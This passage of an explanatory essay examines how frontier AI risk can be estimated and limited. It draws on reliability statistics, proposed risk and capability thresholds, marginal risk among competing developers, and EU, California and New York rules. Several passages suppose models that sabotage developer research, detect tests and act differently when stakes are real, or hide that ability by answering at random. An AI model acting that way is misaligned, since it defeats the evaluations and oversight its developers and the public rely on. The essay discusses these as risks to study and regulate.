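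Butler and Finelli were pessimistic except about systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could check the 1 in a billion requirement in about 16 days. Some important AI decisions may be like this. An agent might rarely get a chance to sabotage its developer's research, but the developer could simulate thousands of them in a day.

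A widely used model could conceivably be tested a very large number of times. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1 in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure, which is the number of requests a model answering a billion a day handles in three days. Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made much longer software tests practical. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the scoring is right.

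Nobody could read 3 billion answers, so another program would have to score them. If it detected only a tenth of the real failures, the upper bound would be ten times higher. If it also raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, people would have 300,000 false alarms to check. Running more tests would not solve the problem of a model that can detect the simulation.

Developers can also look inside a model and record every calculation it makes, whereas the cavity at Davis-Besse grew for years without anyone seeing it. In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators thought it was not yet feasible to interpret how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. Researchers have made progress since, and even partial understanding could reveal a flaw that tests had missed. But if they find no flaw inside a model, they can't estimate a failure rate from that unless they also know how often their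 methods overlook one.

A model's design can provide further evidence about its risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest training models in ways that make them less able to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This could reduce the risk from attackers whose methods nobody has thought to test. The effect on the probability of a catastrophe would still be hard to calculate, for the same reason that engineers can't derive a failure rate for aircraft software from good development practice.

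These advantages help most with frequent harms, such as bad medical advice or help with fraud. A developer can test for those before release and then learn from millions of real uses within days, much faster than a reactor owner learns about core damage. They help less with catastrophes that depend on a determined attacker or on a model that behaves differently when the stakes are real. Littlewood and Strigini thought society could still decide to use a system that engineers could not show to be safe, perhaps under a less demanding requirement at first. They wanted people to treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk, without claiming that the technical evidence proved more than it did.

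## Who sets the acceptable level of AI risk and who can refuse

Even a reliable estimate of an AI model's risk would have to be compared with a limit to determine whether the risk is acceptable. Neither the European Union nor any American state has set a numerical limit on the risk from frontier AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, but each company could choose its own thresholds and how to express them.

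### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

The most direct threshold would limit the risk itself, such as by capping how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a certain disaster. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this the right standard in principle because it concerns the harm that people care about. But they think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model. They recommend using a risk threshold to choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds, because developers can test capabilities more easily than they can estimate risk.

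Take an invented rule that a model may add at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If intelligence agencies expect one serious attempt every 20 years, or 0.05 a year, the model may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most:

0.00001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points

The capability threshold should be the point at which a model without safeguards would exceed the acceptable level of risk. A more capable model would need safeguards that bring its risk back under that level.

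Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also lets a company compare different threats in the same units; otherwise it might unknowingly tolerate ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. But a company that wants to stay under the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack. They also want the estimate to inform the decision without settling it. A company that exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto.

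Whoever sets a limit must also decide which harms count towards it. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. An AI company that tested each of ten threats against a limit meant for their total could accept ten times the intended risk.

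Koessler and colleagues propose no figures for AI, but researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have done so. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, would call a model's risk intolerable if, at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, the model did one of the following:

- It raised the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
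- It improved the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It closed half the gap between a non-expert and an expert, provided that this was an improvement of at least 10 points.

They set these levels below full expert ability to leave a margin of safety. They also recommend ignoring a model's safeguards when applying some thresholds, because attackers can often get around those safeguards.

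The 25-point figure limits how much a model helps each attacker, so the risk it allows depends on how often people attempt an attack. With one attempt every 20 years, a model just under the threshold could add 0.0125 successful attacks a year, or one every 80 years. That is 1,250 times the invented limit above. To meet that limit, safeguards would have to prevent about 99.92% of these extra attacks. Raman and colleagues did not derive their figure from an acceptable number of deaths. They wanted thresholds that were "good, not perfect", and thought ideally someone would add estimates of likelihood and a stated tolerance for risk.

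Raman and colleagues also suggest a threshold for deception, with less confidence. Unless there is strong evidence that a model shares its developers' aims, they would consider it an intolerable risk once it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some current models may already exceed this threshold, since researchers have found that these models can detect tests. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a model could hide the ability by answering at random.

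### Arms races and lower standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies and AI safety organisations setting acceptable levels of risk at all. They work at the AI Now Institute and write mainly about military AI. In their view, people who fear losing a race with China come to see slow safety testing as a danger, and so accept systems that would fail ordinary military or industrial standards. They argue that this policy, though meant to protect the country, weakens it because adversaries can exploit the unreliable systems.

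They point out that nuclear engineers also developed their risk limits during an arms race. Chauncey Starr had worked on the atomic bomb, but he thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. However, Starr proposed limits himself while he worked for the electricity industry's research institute, and a few appointed commissioners used their own judgement to set the NRC's figure of 0.1%. Those commissioners didn't own any reactors, though, and they consulted the public first.

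Anthropic's policy shows how the same reasoning can apply outside the military. Its firmest commitments to pause depend on what competitors do, so careless competitors can weaken its obligations even if everyone at the company is sincere about safety. A dangerous rival may sometimes be a good reason to accept more risk, although Khlaaf and Myers West doubt the promoters' account of the race. A government could weigh that argument without having a product to sell, though governments also want to win such races.

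### A fixed limit

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. In one survey, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case, 1 in 10 million, falls within that range, but the strictest limit in the range is 10,000 times lower.

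Setting a limit for human extinction is harder, because no industry has one. The old Dutch guideline for chemical sites required an accident ten times as deadly to be 100 times rarer. Extended to the deaths of all 8 billion people, it gives a limit of about once in 64 billion trillion years. If an accident ten times as deadly only had to be ten times rarer, the limit would be once in 80 trillion years. Nobody could produce evidence that a model meets either limit, and both leave out the future generations who would never be born.

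The NRC allows nuclear plants to add only a small fraction of the risk that people already face. This approach is of little help in setting a limit on extinction risk from AI, because other extinction risks, such as nuclear war, are also poorly understood, and people live with them without having agreed to them. A fixed limit is therefore more practical for disasters that kill thousands than for the worst outcomes.

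### Added risk with five developers

The NRC limits both added risk and the plant's total risk. AI developers who use marginal risk often measure it against rivals' models and set no limit on total risk.

In a hypothetical case, five developers offer models that would all give a terrorist the same help, which raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 0.6%. If one developer withdrew its model, the terrorist could use another, and the chance would stay at 0.6%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, although the five models together add half a percentage point.

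The total can also grow. Say that each of the five models instead has its own separate 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The developers take turns to replace their models, and each new model may be up to 20% riskier than the riskiest one already available:

| | Riskiest model | All five added together |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| After one round | 0.25% | 0.9% |
| After two rounds | 0.62% | 2.2% |
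| After three rounds | 1.54% | 5.5% |

Every release passes the test, but the total risk ends up eleven times higher. Adding a cap of 0.2% on each model's own risk, similar to the NRC's cap for each plant, would make the fourth release fail and limit the five models' total to 1%. The total could still rise if more developers joined.

Ziosi and colleagues compare this gradual increase to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope, and worry most about models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them. Choosing a different baseline doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include in the baseline the models they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

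A single company can still reasonably consider marginal risk, because it can't control its rivals. But a regulator with authority over all five developers could restrict every one of the models, so it should compare the present risk with the risk if none of them were available.

### What would be reasonably practicable for AI

Under the British duty, most employers only have to show that they follow good practice. Car makers have an international safety standard, ISO 26262, but frontier AI has no established equivalent, as Feakins and colleagues point out. If a regulator accepted developers' current practices as good practice, the companies would be setting their own standard. Even a company that combined the best parts of all twelve developers' policies would have scored little more than half marks in the 2025 review.

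The duty could still have some effect in a young field. Once one developer had shown that a safeguard worked at a tolerable cost, the others would have to adopt it or explain why they couldn't. A developer could also no longer defend a missing safeguard just by saying that its rivals lack it too.

It is less clear whether profit lost to competitors should count as a cost. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million to build and delays a release by a month, causing the company to lose £1 billion of profit to rivals. It reduces the chance of a disaster with a million deaths by 1 in 10,000, which prevents 100 deaths on average. At £2 million per death, preventing them is worth £200 million, and with a gross disproportion factor of 3 the company would have to spend up to £600 million. The safeguard is therefore compulsory if only the engineering cost counts, but not if the lost profit does too. A factor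 of 10 would raise the limit to £2 billion, making the safeguard compulsory in both cases.

The judge in the Edwards case included time in the "sacrifice", so the delay counts. But customers who switch to a rival still get most of the benefit, so society loses much less than £1 billion. The company might reply that the rival is more careless, so the delay makes everyone less safe. That may be true, but it is a claim about risk, and the company should have to support it with evidence instead of counting its lost profit as part of the sacrifice.

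Extinction is also a problem for this test. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite, and they suggest the British duty for handling this. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to reducing the risk, so a developer could never stop adding safeguards. Someone has to choose a finite value. If we count only the people alive today, at £2 million each, the value is £16,000 trillion. A safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in a million would then be worth £16 billion, before any multiplier, but nobody can measure such a small reduction.

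### Benefits for some and risks for others

A drug regulator can approve a dangerous medicine partly because the patients who take the risk also expect to benefit and can refuse the treatment. AI's worst risks also fall on people who never use it. Someone without a computer could die in an epidemic that another person used a model to help start. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one possible acceptance criterion, but a developer can't ask 8 billion people. A decision by an elected government is the nearest substitute, but each government represents only its own citizens.

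Comparing the expected numbers of lives saved and lost doesn't settle whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a model would save a million lives a year by speeding up medical research, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is 800,000 a year, so releasing the model would save more lives than it would take, on average. If the chance were 1 in 5,000, the expected deaths would rise to 1.6 million and the comparison would favour withholding it. Experts' estimates of AI risk often differ by more than this factor of two. Even if the numbers were certain, many people would refuse to let a company take such a chance with their lives.

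The benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators look to aviation to work out how much economic benefit should justify one death, and they estimate that benefit from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries. Raman and colleagues say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. That principle is defensible, but it makes the whole decision depend on which risks count as intolerable.

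Restricting access is one feature of drug approval that carries over fairly well to AI. The FDA can limit a drug to the patients who gain most from it, and a developer can similarly offer a model's advanced biological abilities only to vetted researchers. This keeps much of the benefit while giving far fewer potential attackers access. But restricting access doesn't protect against a model that causes harm inside the company that built it.

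### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an acceptance criterion. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they must decide in advance what makes a risk acceptable and include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that don't reveal its full abilities, and safeguards that people evade. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. If the developer goes ahead, it must give its reasons in a report.

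The Code lets the developer set the acceptable level of risk and express the estimated risk in words such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' own policies often lacked the required safety margin. The developer sends its report to the European Commission's AI Office but doesn't have to wait for approval. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer or order it to restrict or recall a model, and these powers were due to apply from August 2026.

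California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the framework some legal force, but the company decides which commitments to include.

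An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down quickly. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the narrower law that followed didn't cover a hacking incident at OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called that a mistake.

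California has since passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). In September 2026 Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to draw up recommendations on compulsory outside verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown. Moses adds that no law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that a US Justice Department task force is challenging California's AI laws.

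New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that these companies must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

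The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition identifies the disasters developers should consider but sets no limit on how likely they can be. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The final law omitted that ban, which also had no numerical limit but would have given the state a legal ground for objecting to a release.

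The main difference from the older industries is who can refuse:

| Regime | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Who outside the company can refuse permission beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear licensing | The NRC, under a law requiring adequate protection | The NRC |
| British nuclear licensing | Parliament and the courts, with targets set by ONR | ONR |
| Drug approval | The regulator, case by case | The FDA, or the European Commission on the EMA's advice |
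| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with reasons | Nobody |
| SB 53 | The developer | Nobody |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Nobody |

Reactor owners can approve small changes themselves, but only within limits set by the NRC. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78%, depending on the risk, wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

### Should frontier AI need permission?

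In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Congress enacted neither proposal.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined drug-style approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under such a system, a company must run required experiments before the government lets it sell a product. They doubted that a simple version would suit frontier AI. A drug is a particular substance, but it is hard to say what the regulated AI product would be, since developers update models and other companies build on them. Nobody knows the full range of possible harms, which can spread far beyond the user, and responsibility is divided among many companies.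 Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of these obstacles.

Another difficulty is that a developer might replace a model before regulators finish reviewing it. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, and an AI review could be out of date by then. A shorter review would leave less time to find rare problems. A review just before public release would also miss dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally, such as the model sabotaging the company's research. Regulators would have to step in earlier, as they do with nuclear reactors, whose operators need a licence before loading fuel.

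Licensing is also expensive. Large companies can afford lawyers and long safety cases more easily than new ones, so licensing could protect the companies it is meant to control from competition. Fingleton's review found that British nuclear companies often paid for unnecessary safeguards because arguing with the regulator would cost more. If AI regulation had the same effect, people would wait longer for useful models and gain little safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, argues for starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

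The third objection is false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty, and that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to price. A developer that reports a risk of 0.9 in a million against a limit of 1 in a million may only have chosen assumptions that keep the estimate under the limit. This is a strong argument against basing the decision on a number, but a weak one against giving an outside body the power to refuse, because the FDA refuses drugs without any general limit on risk, and ONR can reject a safety case for being poorly argued.

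An outside body that can refuse still needs enough staff to understand the evidence. The NRC has thousands of employees and decades of experience, and it still missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).
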